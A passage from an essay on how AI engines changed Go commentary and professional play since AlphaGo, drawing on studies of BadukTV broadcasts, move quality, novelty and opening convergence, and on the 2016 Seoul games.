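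Kwak checked 150 sentences that the rules had identified as being about AI and judged that 145 of them were. But in a check of 255 sentences from recent videos, the rules had caught only three of the six about AI. The real share of AI talk could therefore be twice the measured share, though six sentences are too few to tell. One of the sentences the rules missed was a pun that blends the name of Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, with the Korean for "artificial intelligence".

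Kwak did all the main coding alone. To check its reliability, Kwak recoded 100 sentences two weeks later, and a second Korean speaker coded them independently. Agreement on whether a sentence was about AI was 0.98 both times, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on whether the commentator sounded doubtful was only 0.42, and Kwak thinks this was mostly because the second coder did not know Go. The study is therefore reliable on how often commentators mention the engine, but not on how often they disagree with it.

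In 54 broadcasts from 2021 or later, most of them on television channels, a win graph was visible for an average of 97.99 per cent of the time. Yet only 2.63 per cent of BadukTV sentences from those years were about AI. The contrast is less striking than it looks because the first figure measures screen time and the second counts sentences. A football score also stays on the screen throughout the match, and commentators seldom read it out. Kwak argues, however, that Go commentators still read out the engine's figures but leave out the word "AI". The BadukTV data only partly support this.

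| Period on BadukTV | AI-related sentences found | Share of all sentences | Only name the AI | Only use its figures or graph | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2016 | none that were genuine | about 0% | – | – | – |
| March 2016–2017 | 72 | 0.38% | 76.4% | 23.6% | 0% |
| 2018–2020 | 916 | 1.35% | 40.9% | 55.5% | 3.6% |
| 2021–2025 | 2,098 | 2.63% | 50.1% | 46.3% | 3.5% |

By 2020, commentators were reading out the AI's figures more often than they named the AI, but naming then recovered a little. Both became more common as a share of everything they said. Commentators named the AI in about 3 of every 1,000 sentences in 2016–2017 and in 14 from 2021 on, while sentences with its figures or graph rose from about 1 to 13 per 1,000.

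The early part of the shift is also hard to interpret. It starts from only 72 sentences, spoken when commentators had few engine figures to read out. The BadukTV videos for 2018–2020 come from the second half of 2020, when the six broadcasts that Kwak checked showed an engine display about 87 per cent of the time. Much of the change may come from the channel adding a display.

From 2021 on, sentences that used only the engine's figures or graph made up 61.5 per cent of talk about AI on the two television channels combined, and 71.3 per cent on the five individual channels. Only BadukTV has videos from all four periods, so the data don't show how much the other channels have changed since 2016. The sample also favours popular broadcasts of major matches.

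### A move that a human could not play

In the most useful remarks in Kwak's study, commentators distinguish the best move from the best move for a human. One says that a line "goes to 55%, but a human cannot really play it that way". Another calls a move the AI's answer but adds that "honestly it is hard for a human to find". Both accept the engine's verdict and add how hard it is for a human to find or play the moves, which the number on the screen does not show.

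An engine's win estimate assumes that the engine will also choose the moves that follow. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) describes the same problem in chess, where the recommended sequences often require more precision than most players can manage.

Suppose an engine gives move A a 55 per cent chance of winning and move B 52 per cent. Move A works only if the player finds four exact moves afterwards. A professional who finds each of them 80 per cent of the time will find all four about 41 per cent of the time. If a miss cuts the chance of winning to 35 per cent, then

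chance of winning with A = 0.41 × 55% + 0.59 × 35% ≈ 43%.

If B is easy to follow up, it is the better choice for this player by nine percentage points. A commentator who knows which follow-ups professionals tend to miss can give better advice here than the engine, but may also misjudge what is hard.

Commentators also explain what the engine's figures mean. "Put simply, even if the point gap shrinks, Black's chances of winning rise," one tells viewers. In 2016 many professionals missed this about AlphaGo's late concessions, but commentators now point it out routinely.

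At other times commentators repeat the engine's verdict without comment, as in "It says to block on this side now". In live chats, Kwak found one viewer who concluded that KataGo's reading "really is weak", but most of those who took a side deferred to the engine.

### Whether professionals play better

The largest study of whether players have improved is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, by Minkyu Shin and colleagues. It covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, where players seem to learn most from engines. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points between its chance of winning and that of KataGo's move, so a move with a 52 per cent chance scores 97 if KataGo's has 55.

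Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scores 50, and one whose first came at move 25 scores 35.

Decision quality in human games changed comparatively little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty had been falling, because the first new move came later in a game as more games were recorded, but it jumped after AlphaGo. Before then, new moves scored on average 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, so commentators trained before 2016 had some reason to distrust an unfamiliar move. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which closed most of the gap.

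Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would raise a player's chance of winning after the opening from 50 to roughly 68 per cent against an opponent who had not improved. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who trains with engines, still interprets the same data as evidence of a minimal effect. The moves are also rated by KataGo, so players who copy its preferences will score well even where another move is equally good.

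Players who could not use engines provide better evidence that engines caused the rise. *Computers and chess masters* reports that another study by Shin's group found no significant improvement among Korean professionals serving in the army, who lacked access to the new programs, while their peers did improve significantly. It also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

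### Understanding or repetition

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had merely memorised the engine's choices. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's, but the quality of the remaining moves still rose after AlphaGo. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, even though 99 per cent of games have left every recorded sequence by move 21. It rose too in replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's line.

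These tests rule out players who recite whole games, but not those who recite parts of them. A player can use a memorised corner sequence in a position nobody has seen before, and the sequence may come from an older engine or be KataGo's second choice. Choi and colleagues studied such sequences, taking the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up about 8 to 13 per cent of those played before strong engines appeared and as much as 37 per cent soon afterwards. One pattern, almost never played before, rose to 18.7 per cent.

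The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals played and 52.6 per cent of those that the bottom tenth played. Choi and colleagues suggest that only the best players can make full use of engines' moves because engines don't explain them, but the figures would look the same if the best players simply memorised more. Players now spend less time on these sequences and more on the later game, where preparation cannot help.

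Professionals followed authority before engines existed. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called a particular eighth move poor. Beheim found that professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable winning record. He also found that engines had a modest effect on the first two moves of the game, and that this effect faded within a few years. This doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues, since players can keep the same first moves and change what they do next in the corners.

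*Matilda* (2026) describes models that predict human moves with and without searching possible continuations. Searching improved the predictions about equally for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, which suggests that the 2025 professionals were not simply reproducing memorised engine moves. The samples were small, about 40,000 decisions, and the result concerns how predictable the moves are, not how well players understand them.

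*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how entangled positions are by having KataGo predict who will own each point, adding a random stone, and recording which groups and disputed areas change together. Professionals now keep more parts of the board unsettled at once than they did before 2016, which brings them closer to how engines play. But in balanced positions their error rate climbs through the late middle game, while the engines' seems to stay low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter entangled positions faster than they have learned to judge them. The trend toward entanglement began around 2008, so the engines that followed AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause.

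Matching an engine's moves is weak evidence that a player is copying it. *How AI changed the way Go players think*, from dig.watch, describes professionals training by replicating an engine's suggestions, and reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the engine's more than 37 per cent of the time. The match rate in the 1950–2021 data is 40 per cent, and most of that data predates strong engines. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, but 37 per cent alone does not show that Shin copies the engine.

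Shin Jin-seo also played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he lost game one heavily after an unexpected early move, then won the next two. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start in game two, and that his win was the first official one by a professional over KataGo.

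How players use an engine probably matters as much as whether they use one. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 online chess players and found that asking for engine feedback on successes lowered later performance, while asking for it on failures raised it. Players mostly asked about their successes. Lee Sedol is gloomier about Go, which he says has become "a game with a predetermined answer", as quoted in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*.

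### The Seoul games with a number on the screen

A modern engine's graph would have prevented the largest errors of 2016. In game one it would have shown White ahead while commentators were celebrating Lee's territory in the lower left. In game two it would have stayed almost level through move 37, which would at least have discouraged anyone from calling the move bad. In game four it would very probably have dropped as soon as AlphaGo answered the wedge at K10, so commentators could have seen that something had gone wrong before the strange moves that followed.

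It matters which number the screen shows, though. According to Kwak, BadukTV's display in 2020 showed the engine's estimate of the lead in points, and only later a win percentage. When AlphaGo gave up points late in its games in Seoul, a display of points alone would have shown its lead shrinking and might have strengthened the belief that it was making mistakes.

In March 2016, any evaluation on the screen would have had to come from AlphaGo itself. With it, the commentators would have avoided their mistakes in game one but been misled for eight moves in game four. Kim Myungwan, who seems to have spotted the error at once, would have had to contradict the screen. AlphaGo's expected continuations would not have prepared anyone for move 37 either. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes Fan Hui, who saw in DeepMind's data that AlphaGo had not been considering the move shortly before and found it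 only after Lee's move 36.

A graph also doesn't explain why a move is good. Redmond could not have learned from one why a fifth-line shoulder hit was worth the territory it gave away, or whether the stone was on the right point. Researchers are trying to explain moves by other means. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) presents a method that compares two candidate moves and looks for what becomes true after one but not the other. Its explanations identify ideas that tend to occur in good positions, which need not be the engine's reasons for choosing a move.

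Language models can now explain Go moves in ordinary language. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), more than twenty amateurs rated such explanations. One example justifies an opening move with the maxims that corners come before sides and that a player should "enter slowly". These maxims are familiar and easy to follow, but they would have counted against several of AlphaGo's best moves, so a fluent explanation can be a poor guide to why a surprising move works.

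The display also makes it harder to know what a commentator thinks. Kwak describes commentators on individual channels saying "This side looks good" while pointing at a move the engine has marked. A listener cannot tell whether they would have chosen it themselves. When Kim looked for a way to make the wedge work and found none, the judgement was plainly Kim's own, but nobody could have been sure of that if an engine had marked Black's refutation at L10 in blue on the screen.
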